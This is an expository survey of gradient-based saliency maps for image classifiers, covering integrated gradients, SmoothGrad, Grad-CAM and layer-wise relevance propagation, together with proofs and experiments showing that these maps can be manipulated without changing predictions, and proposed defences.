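# Gradient explanations of neural networks: how they can be manipulated and whether clean saliency maps are faithful

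## What a gradient explanation is and what it would mean for one to be faithful

A gradient explanation is an account of why a neural network gave a particular output for a particular input, based on the slopes of that output with respect to the input values. For an image classifier, it is usually a saliency map, a picture that gives each pixel a score for its supposed importance to the prediction. Engineers use these maps to look for faults in their models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. The maps take little computation and often look sensible, but they are open to dispute, partly because researchers have found ways to change a map drastically without changing the network's prediction, and partly because nobody can check a map against an independent record of what a large network used.

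### From the classifier to its gradient

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers, $x$, with one number for each pixel and colour channel. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by learned weights and then applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score $z_c$ for each class $c$, the logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

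$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Training a network means choosing weights $\theta$ that make its average error on a set of labelled images small. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on robustness, expresses this as minimising $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(x_i, y_i; \theta)$, where the loss $L$ is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label $y_i$ for image $x_i$.

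The input gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to the input values, $\nabla_x z_c = (\partial z_c/\partial x_1, \partial z_c/\partial x_2, \dots)$. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when one input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure used to find derivatives during training, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

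The simplest case is a model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses as an illustration. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ at every input. Suppose the weights are 3 and 0.5 and the input is (1, 10), so the output is 8. Adding one unit to $x_1$ adds 3 to the output, and adding one unit to $x_2$ adds 0.5. The effect per unit is the same however large the change, so the two weights fully explain the model.

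A deep network has no such fixed weights on its pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) therefore approximated the logit near a given image $x_0$ by a linear function, $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is the input gradient at $x_0$. Their saliency map shows, at each pixel, the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels. They used logits rather than softmax probabilities because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. They gave this reason for a related task, generating an image that typifies a class.

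### The maps built from gradients

Plain gradient maps of ordinary networks look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the background as well as the object. Most of the other methods began as attempts to get a better picture, or a better measure of importance, from gradients.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by its pixel's value. In the two-input model, this gives 3 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, which add up to the output of 8 and reverse the plain gradient's ranking. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero, so if zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball.

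Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence, usually an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has travelled:

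$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two outputs, but how that total is split among the inputs depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, gives the example $f = x_1x_2$ at $x = (1, 1)$. Each input scores 1/2 with a baseline of (0, 0), but changing the baseline to (1, 0) gives the second input the full score of 1, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

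SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. They judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit was off when the image went through. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal if it is negative, so only chains of positive influence reach the pixels. The resulting pictures are very sharp. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), who proposed the method in *Striving for Simplicity*, said that it does not compute a true gradient.

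*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight for that grid, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive part. This gives a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network in the paper, which the method then enlarges to the size of the image. Multiplying the heat map by a guided backpropagation map restores fine detail, and the result is called guided Grad-CAM.

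The last method, layer-wise relevance propagation, comes from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). It treats the output as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backward, layer by layer. In the basic rule, a unit's relevance is divided among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to that unit's input. The total stays the same from one layer to the next, so the pixel scores sum to the output. Bach and colleagues define the method by this conservation requirement, which many sharing rules satisfy. Some of those rules stay close to the gradient. Sarpong and Commey note that in a ReLU network without constant (bias) terms, one common rule gives the same result as gradient times input.

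### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They write about language models, but their argument applies equally to images. An explanation can have either property without the other, so choosing the saliency map that best picks out the object is not a reliable way to find a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it in weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

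They imagine a system that marks words in a text as important to a model's answer. It marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking marks, but the marks would have no connection with what the model used. So a study showing that an explanation helps its users does not establish that the explanation is faithful.

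Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not involve human judgement of its quality. Anyone who could tell by looking whether a map matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the map. The same objection applies to scoring a map by how much of it falls inside a box someone has drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlight pixels on the leaf. If the network uses the leaf as a clue, as it might well do, a map confined to the butterfly would look more plausible but be less faithful.

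Jacovi and Goldberg also object to yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. Any explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two disagree. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the right standard for comparing one kind of network with another, but it requires a measure of faithfulness, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem of validation, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, and the proxies they use rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

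### The slope at a point and the effect of a real change

A gradient could be faithful to either of two things. One is the slope of the output at the exact image being explained. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) formalizes this as a requirement that if a pixel $x_i$ has the score $s_i$, raising that pixel by a small amount $h$ must change the output by about $h \cdot s_i$, with an error that shrinks faster than $h$. The gradient meets this requirement by definition, and the paper proves that no other set of scores can. In this sense, the input gradient of every differentiable network is perfectly faithful, however noisy it looks.

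People who consult a saliency map usually want to know what the model relies on, such as whether it would still have answered "dog" without the ears or against a different background. Those are large changes, and the slope at one point may be a poor guide to them. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is correctly 0, since a small change in either direction doesn't affect the output. But the output is 1 only because $x$ is well above 0, and a map that gives $x$ a score of 0 doesn't show this. This problem is usually called saturation. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give $x$ a score of 1.

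A measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the dependence on the size of the change explicit. It subtracts some perturbation $I$ from the input, uses the explanation $\phi$ to predict how much the output $s$ will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall. In the notation of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the infidelity is

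$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

and lower is better. Take the one-input network at $x = 2$ again. If the perturbation is 0.5, the output does not move, the gradient predicts no movement, and its error is zero. If the perturbation is 2, the output falls by 1, the gradient still predicts nothing, and its squared error is 1. The average slope between 0 and 2, which is one half, does the reverse: it is exactly right about the large change and wrong about the small one. Neither number is *the* faithful explanation until somebody has said which changes matter. Yeh and colleagues themselves advise comparing raw gradients only with other measures of local sensitivity, and gradient times input only with other estimates of contribution.

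The two senses agree when the gradient stays nearly the same over the region that the reader cares about, as it does everywhere in a linear model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) generalizes this point. A function's gradient at a single point is uninformative if we know only that the function's slopes stay below some bound, but it becomes informative if we also know that the gradient changes slowly around that point.

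Ordinary image networks do not appear to have such steady gradients. Smilkov and colleagues added noise too faint for a person to see to an image, then measured the gradient at one pixel along the short line between the two versions. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the gradient varied widely. They inferred that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from meaningless local variation. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

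Averaging the signed gradients over noisy copies of an image gives a cleaner map, but Sarpong and Commey show that the result is exactly the gradient of a different function. That function is a blurred model whose output at each image is the average of the original model's outputs over noisy versions of that image. The cleaner map is therefore perfectly faithful, in the first sense, to the blurred model, which is not the model in use. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) raises the same concern about smoothing methods in general, which make maps clearer but may make them less faithful to the original network.

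### Realistic inputs and the data manifold

Larger changes to an input raise the question of which changes are realistic. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixel values look like static. Photographs occupy a thin region of the input space, called the data manifold, and a change that leaves this region is off-manifold. Suppose, to adapt an example from Sarpong and Commey, that two pixels have the same value in every realistic image. The realistic inputs then lie on a diagonal line, and changing one pixel without the other leaves that line. Each of the two gradient entries describes the effect of such a single-pixel change. Training examples don't directly constrain how a model behaves off the manifold, so its slopes there can be more or less an accident of training. The problem can also affect integrated gradients. The straight path from a black image to a photograph begins with almost black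 copies of the photograph, and Sarpong and Commey warn that these can lie off the manifold.

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks that agree on *every* possible input receive the same explanation. Gradients satisfy this requirement because they depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. Testing on real data can check only whether two networks agree on realistic inputs, which is a much weaker condition.

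### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial examples show that slopes in unrealistic directions have consequences. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often invisible to people, chosen to make the network fail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define one standard kind of alteration as the change $r$ that raises the loss the most while its size $\|r\|$ stays within a limit $\epsilon$. They report that such changes exist for almost any image that a standard network classifies correctly, even though the same networks withstand a great deal of *random* noise.

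A linear model shows how both can be true. Suppose its input is a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, and every slope is 0.01 in size, with mixed signs. If each value changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04. If each change follows the sign of its slope, the effects add up and the score moves by about 15. An attacker can produce the larger change using only the input gradient, including its specks. So at least some of what looks like noise in a gradient map can be real sensitivity, and a map that smoothed it away would hide a weakness of the model.

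Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness by training on the worst-case images in place of the originals. Formally, it replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss that any permitted change can produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|r_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L(x_i + r_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

In practice, the trainer alternates between the two parts. It takes a few gradient steps on the *image* to find a change that raises the loss under the current weights, then one gradient step on the *weights* to reduce that loss. A network that reaches a low loss this way is a robust model, meaning that its output cannot move far under any small change within the budget, including the off-manifold changes that ordinary training does not constrain.

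Robust models also have cleaner input gradients than standard ones, with fewer scattered specks and often a recognisable outline of the object, although they were not trained for this. These gradients may be a more faithful guide to what the networks rely on, or only a more plausible one.

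## Proofs that a model's predictions do not determine its gradients

Two networks can make identical predictions and still have very different gradients, so good predictions alone do not guarantee an informative saliency map. Several proofs show this, and they differ in what they hold fixed and in how easily a careful user can avoid the problem.

### One function added to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the softmax. Suppose someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

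$$\frac{\exp(z_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp(z_c)}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp(z_k)} = p_c$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves every probability unchanged on every input, but it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla_x z_c$ to $\nabla_x z_c + \nabla_x g$, where $g$ can be any differentiable function.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes, with logits $2x_1$ and $0$. The gradient of the first logit is $(2, 0)$, which is sensible because $x_2$ has no effect on either logit. Adding $100x_2$ to both logits changes them from 2 and 0 to 102 and 100 at the input $(1, 1)$, but the probability of the first class stays at 0.88. The gradient of the first logit is now $(2, 100)$. A saliency map made from it would mark $x_2$ as fifty times as important as $x_1$, although changing $x_2$ cannot change any probability.

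Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activity in the top left cell of the network's final pooling layer, multiplied it by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM heat maps computed from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heat maps computed from the probabilities after the softmax did not change. Further training would not remove the alteration, because the training loss does not depend on the added term. The derivative of the loss with respect to that term is therefore zero, and the altered network would learn the same weights as the original.

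The shift doesn't need an extra connection. A network's last layer usually computes each logit by multiplying a list of features by a list of weights for that class. Adding one fixed list to the weights of every class adds the same amount to every logit. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, built two last layers that differ in this way and therefore always give the same predictions. They tested layer-wise relevance propagation on a grid of pictures from different classes, and the share of positive relevance that fell on the picture of the class being explained was 65.7 per cent for one layer and 11.9 per cent for the other.

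Other kinds of output have the same gap. When a network's raw output is a point in the plane and its prediction is only the angle of that point, an ordinary gradient of the raw output includes a part for the point's distance from the centre, which the prediction ignores (*Attribution Through the Decoder*, 2026).

### Gradients of the probability or the loss

The natural reply is to take the gradient of something that the shift cannot reach. The log-probability of a class has the gradient

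$$\nabla_x \log p_c = \nabla_x z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k$$

Any $\nabla_x g$ cancels, because it appears in the first term and, since the probabilities add up to one, appears in full with the opposite sign in the second. In the two-class example, the gradient of the first class's log-probability at $x_1 = 1$ is about $(0.24, 0)$ before and after the change. The usual training loss is the negative of this log-probability, so its gradient does not change either. The gradient of the difference between the two logits is also unchanged, at $(2, 0)$.

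This reply succeeds against the softmax argument, and it is a good reason to distrust maps of single logits. But the gradient of the log-probability becomes tiny when the network is nearly certain. At $x_1 = 10$ it is about 0.000000004, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can then dominate the map.

Adding a ripple of height $\epsilon$ to the loss, such as $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ for a single input $x$, changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but changes its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$, and $m$ can be arbitrarily large. With many inputs, a ripple in their sum can shift every entry of the gradient by up to $m\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $m$ is 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while each gradient entry can change by up to 10. On pixel values between 0 and 1, this ripple repeats about six times between adjacent brightness levels of an ordinary 8-bit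 image, so one could not trace its shape from the stored images.

The ripple is a weaker construction than the softmax shift, which leaves the probabilities exactly the same. The ripple preserves the loss only approximately, and it needs a function whose gradient changes greatly over tiny distances. A limit on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes from place to place, would exclude it.

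### Freedom off the data manifold

A third proof uses directions that leave the data manifold. It needs no sharp ripples, and it still works when probabilities replace logits. If the model computes $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two pixels from earlier that always match in realistic images, its gradient is $(1, 1)$. Adding $\lambda(x_1 - x_2)$, which is zero on every realistic image, leaves the outputs on those images unchanged but makes the gradient $(1 + \lambda,\, 1 - \lambda)$. The map then gives all the credit to the first pixel when $\lambda = 1$, where the gradient is $(2, 0)$, and all of it to the second when $\lambda = -1$.

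*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proved that the same construction works on curved manifolds and for almost any map. Near any realistic image, one can choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the data manifold and all the others are zero on it. One then adds a sum $\sum_i v_i x_i$ over those other coordinates to the classifier. The sum is zero on the manifold, so predictions there don't change, but the slope along each of those other coordinates changes by $v_i$, which can be chosen freely. The rest of the proof joins these local pieces into one smooth function.

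The theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth manifold whose dimension $d$ is much smaller than the number of inputs $D$, and that the classifier's slopes are bounded. Then for any classifier and any target map, there is a second classifier that agrees with the first on the entire data manifold and whose explanation is close to the target. If the maps are scaled so that no entry is larger than one half, the mean squared difference between the explanation and the target is at most $d/D$. This is because only the $d$ slopes along the manifold are fixed, and each adds at most $1/D$ to the difference. If realistic images had 10,000 pixels but could vary in only 100 independent directions, the difference would be at most 0.01. The result holds for plain gradients, gradient times input and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

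"Fairwashing" in the title means hiding a model's discrimination behind a respectable explanation. Anders and colleagues illustrate it with a bank whose classifier gives an applicant's gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. An inspector who looked at the gradient would notice the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The quantity $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient for gender, income and taxes is now $(0.9,\, 400.1,\, -1000)$, which makes gender appear hardly to matter.

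A proof that some smooth function exists does not show that a network of ordinary size can compute it. So Anders and colleagues trained networks to do it, minimising

$$\sum_i \|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\|^2$$

where $g$ is the original network, $\tilde g$ the manipulated one, $h_{\tilde g}$ its explanation and $h^t$ the target map, for which they chose a picture of the number 42. The first sum keeps the outputs alike and the second pulls the explanations toward the target, with $\gamma$ setting the balance. They used handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On images that the networks had not seen in training, the maps closely resembled the 42, with a score of about 0.8 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single manipulated network fooled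 plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients together.

### Projecting the map onto the tangent space

Anders and colleagues derive a defence from the same geometry. The tangent space at an image is the set of directions that run along the data manifold at that point. Two classifiers that agree everywhere on the manifold must have the same slopes in those directions. If the user removes the part of the gradient at right angles to the tangent space, the two classifiers get the same explanation.

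In the two-pixel example, the only realistic direction is the diagonal. Projecting $(2, 0)$ onto it gives $(1, 1)$, and so does projecting $(0, 2)$ or any other gradient the trick can produce. For the bank, both the original and the manipulated gradient become roughly $(0.9,\, 0.09,\, 0.03)$, so gender again ranks highest.

The tangent space has no known formula for real images, so the user must estimate it. For the digit and clothing images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR-10 photographs were too sparse for that, so they trained a second network to compress and rebuild the images and used its derivatives, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe applying the method to high-dimensional datasets such as ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. On the datasets they tested,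 the projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike and were less noisy than the unprojected ones. Training a network to manipulate the projected maps directly was much less successful.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a related method that changes the model instead of the map. During training, it penalizes the distance between each input gradient and its projection onto the manifold.

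The projection makes a map harder to fake, but it also discards the off-manifold slopes that adversarial examples can exploit, and a user needs those slopes to see where the model is fragile.

### Shifting the inputs

The next result concerns two networks that give the same outputs on differently coded data. For the earlier linear model $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at the input $(1, 10)$, gradient times input gives scores of 3 and 5. If an engineer subtracts 10 from the second input when recording the data, the same case becomes $(1, 0)$, and the model needs an added constant of 5 to still output 8. The gradient is still $(3, 0.5)$, but gradient times input now gives scores of 3 and 0.

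Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, ran this test on two networks that classify handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same images with 1 subtracted from every value. The networks had identical weights, but the constants in the second network's first layer were adjusted to cancel the shift, so both gave the same outputs for corresponding images. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced the same maps for both networks. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps. Integrated gradients with a black baseline produced the same maps, because the pixel value for black shifted with the rest of the data.

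The black baseline also failed when the shift was less even. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint hand-drawn cat to the digit images and again cancelled it inside the network, but the cat appeared in the maps explaining the network's digit classifications.

They conclude that these methods fail to attribute correctly. A milder reading of the first experiment is that the fault lies in using a zero baseline without considering how the images were coded. In the shifted coding, zero stands for white instead of black, so the two maps compare the same image with different backgrounds. Even on this reading, the maps are no safer to use, because someone who sees only the map cannot tell whether the image was compared with black or white.

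### Methods whose scores add up

The scores of integrated gradients add up to the change in output from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this property, which seems protective, can make a method useless for questions about what happens near the input. They call a method complete if it has this property, averaging over the baselines if there are several. They call it linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own function. Integrated gradients satisfy both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

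A model with one input shows why. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose that near 1 the model computes $f(x) = x$, so raising the input raises the output. The score is then 1 if $f(0) = 0$, 0 if $f(0) = 1$, and $-2$ if $f(0) = 3$, although the model behaves the same way near the input in all three cases. Another model could compute $2 - x$ near 1, where raising the input *lowers* the output, and with $f(0) = 0$ it would also get a score of 1. So the score alone can't show whether raising the input slightly would raise or lower the output.

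The general theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves while one input stays within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, such as "rising" and "falling". The user may apply any decision rule to the scores, including one that involves chance. The rule's guaranteed rate of success on one description is at most one minus its guaranteed rate on the other, a limit that tossing a weighted coin already reaches. For example, a rule that recognises every falling model at least 90 per cent of the time must mistake some rising model for a falling one at least 90 per cent of the time.

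The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie farther than $\delta$ from that value, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. Second, the set of models must be rich enough to include every model that behaves as described near the input and is piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second assumption. The methods do work for linear models, which do not meet it.

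The theorem does not cover every attribution method, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that none can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. It does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test perfectly distinguishes models that are sensitive to an input from models that are not, provided the changes to that input are small enough. For larger changes, the gradient can also fail, as it does under saturation.

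A guarantee for every possible model is demanding, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages over models. For simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve, they proved that under mild conditions a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

They then trained ordinary networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, ten networks for each, and tested how well explanations predicted whether raising or lowering an input by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were often much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result deserves some caution because each test concerned a single pixel. When the changes were smaller than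 about a hundredth of the range, the computed output sometimes did not change, so there may have been little for any map to predict.

They advise choosing a specific question first, then testing it directly by changing the input and running the network again. If any of ten watermark pixels affects the output of a suitably smooth model, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The test would produce no false alarms.

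### What ordinary training leaves undetermined

Apart from those last experiments, almost everything so far concerns what someone could build. In the examples of the bank, the 42 and the cat, people set out to produce a particular map. Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure, given that logit gradients can be arbitrary. They suggest that the logits also come to model the data, and they tested this hypothesis in separate experiments.

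The two-pixel example illustrates what training does when nobody manipulates the model. Suppose the model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the two pixels are always equal, and the task requires the weights to add up to 2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. Random starting weights of 0.3 and $-0.1$ end up as 1.2 and 0.8. The off-manifold slope is an accident of the starting weights, as Anders and colleagues argue, but it is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 that the bank used.

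A similar argument applies inside deep networks. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) points out that each update to a layer's weights lies along the activity that the layer received, so the learned part of a network's gradients comes to lie roughly within the region that the activity occupies. The part outside that region is random and remains from the start of training.

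A small chance difference in starting weights can change how a map ranks the pixels. If the two starting weights had been swapped, the second pixel would have ranked higher, but the two models would make the same predictions on all realistic images. A correct ranking for one model is therefore wrong for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises this with a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the inputs can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models.

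The evidence from trained networks is mixed. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Akata and colleagues (2022) compared gradients with estimated tangent spaces of the data manifold on handwritten characters, small photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They found that a network can generalise well to new images without its gradients aligning with the manifold. Adversarial training improved the alignment on every dataset. So ordinary training leaves an off-manifold component in the gradient, even when the network performs well on test data.

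The off-manifold component can still be useful, though. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem of Anders and colleagues to the internal states of language models. They proved that someone could alter a gradient-based readout of those states without altering the model's outputs, and did so in one model, replacing "banana" with "toaster" in the readout for a sentence about fruit flies. But when they applied the projection remedy to untampered models, the readout became much worse. Much of its useful information was in the off-manifold component, which they believe still reflects the models' training. They worked with internal states and averaged over many of them, so the finding may not carry over to single maps of image pixels.

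The freedom in the softmax also seems to matter in practice. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not require a common shift of the logits to be systematically related to the image. Gairola and colleagues compared the usual loss with one that scores each class separately, so that adding a constant to every logit changes the loss. They kept the body of each network fixed and retrained only the last layer. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the share of positive relevance that fell on the right picture in a grid rose from 52 to 92 per cent for one network and from 19 to 51 per cent for another. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on conventional networks. Gairola and colleagues hypothesise that the shifts explain the difference, and relevance landing on the right picture is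 only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Still, the choice of a standard loss changed the maps a great deal without any attempt to manipulate them.

How much the proofs should worry a user therefore depends on who built the model. A developer inspecting their own network faces only the arbitrary gradient components left over from training, whose size has to be measured. A regulator who receives a model from a bank faces a greater risk, because the bank can manipulate the model to produce the saliency map it wants. Anders and colleagues conclude that a common explanation method cannot be used to prove that a decision process is fair.

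### Whether a manipulated gradient is unfaithful

One objection to calling any of these maps false is that a manipulated gradient is still the exact slope of the manipulated function. If a map is faithful when it gives the slope at a point, these maps are faithful, because the manipulation changed the model and the maps correctly changed with it.

The objection fails for the softmax shift once the user specifies what they want explained. The gradient $(2, 100)$ correctly describes the logit, but it is wrong as an explanation of the prediction, which also depends on the other logits. The gradient of the log-probability corrects this error.

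The bank's case is harder because the manipulation changes the slopes of the output itself. If a clerk mistyped the taxes by 0.01 and left the income alone, the score would move by 10, far more than any change of gender could move it. The gradient's entry of $-1000$ for taxes correctly describes this sensitivity, and its entry of 0.9 for gender is still correct. The gradient also correctly predicts the effect of a realistic change in income. Raising income by 1 raises taxes by 0.4, so the score changes by $400.1 - 400 = 0.1$, exactly as in the original model. The manipulated gradient therefore predicts how the output responds to small realistic changes as well as the original gradient does.

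The inspector goes wrong by ranking the gradient's entries individually by size. This treats each entry as the importance of its input, but two of the entries describe changes that no applicant can present and that cancel in every real case. A saliency map makes this mistake easy because it ranks pixels separately, even though neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for individual inputs fail even on very simple functions when a group of inputs is correlated, and that scores for whole groups can succeed.

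The manipulated gradient therefore seems faithful about the slope but not about what the model relies on among realistic inputs. Knowing the slope still has some value, because a model with a slope of $-1000$ in an unrealistic direction has a real weakness that an attacker could use. Adversarial training works against such slopes, so it leaves less room for the bank's trick in a robust model. It does not prevent the softmax shift, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes none of them on any image, adversarial or otherwise. A robust model could therefore have arbitrarily misleading logit gradients, and if those gradients look clean, the robustness requirement alone did not force them to.

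## Experiments that change the saliency map and leave the prediction alone

The proofs show that misleading maps are possible, but not how easy they are to produce for a network of ordinary size, or what else changes along with the map. Some experimenters alter the image without changing the network, which changes the map for that image only. Others retrain the network instead, which can change the map for every image it receives.

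### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for pairs of images that look the same to a person and get the same label from the network, but have very different maps. If $I(x)$ is the map for image $x$ and $D$ measures the difference between two maps, they looked for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

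with the further condition that the label stays the same. The limit means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried several versions of $D$. One lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Both are untargeted, meaning that they push the map away from the original without specifying what the new map should look like. The researchers also tried shifting importance to a region they chose. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck.

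Ghorbani and colleagues ran their main test on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image network, classified correctly. They computed saliency maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but the maps changed greatly. Integrated gradients were the hardest to alter.

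By one measure, random noise of the same size caused much of the change that the deliberate changes did. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after the noise was added. An image of this size has about 50,000 pixels, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 2 per cent. The exact ranking of the pixels is therefore fragile even without an attack. But random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, and moving the whole highlighted area took a deliberate search.

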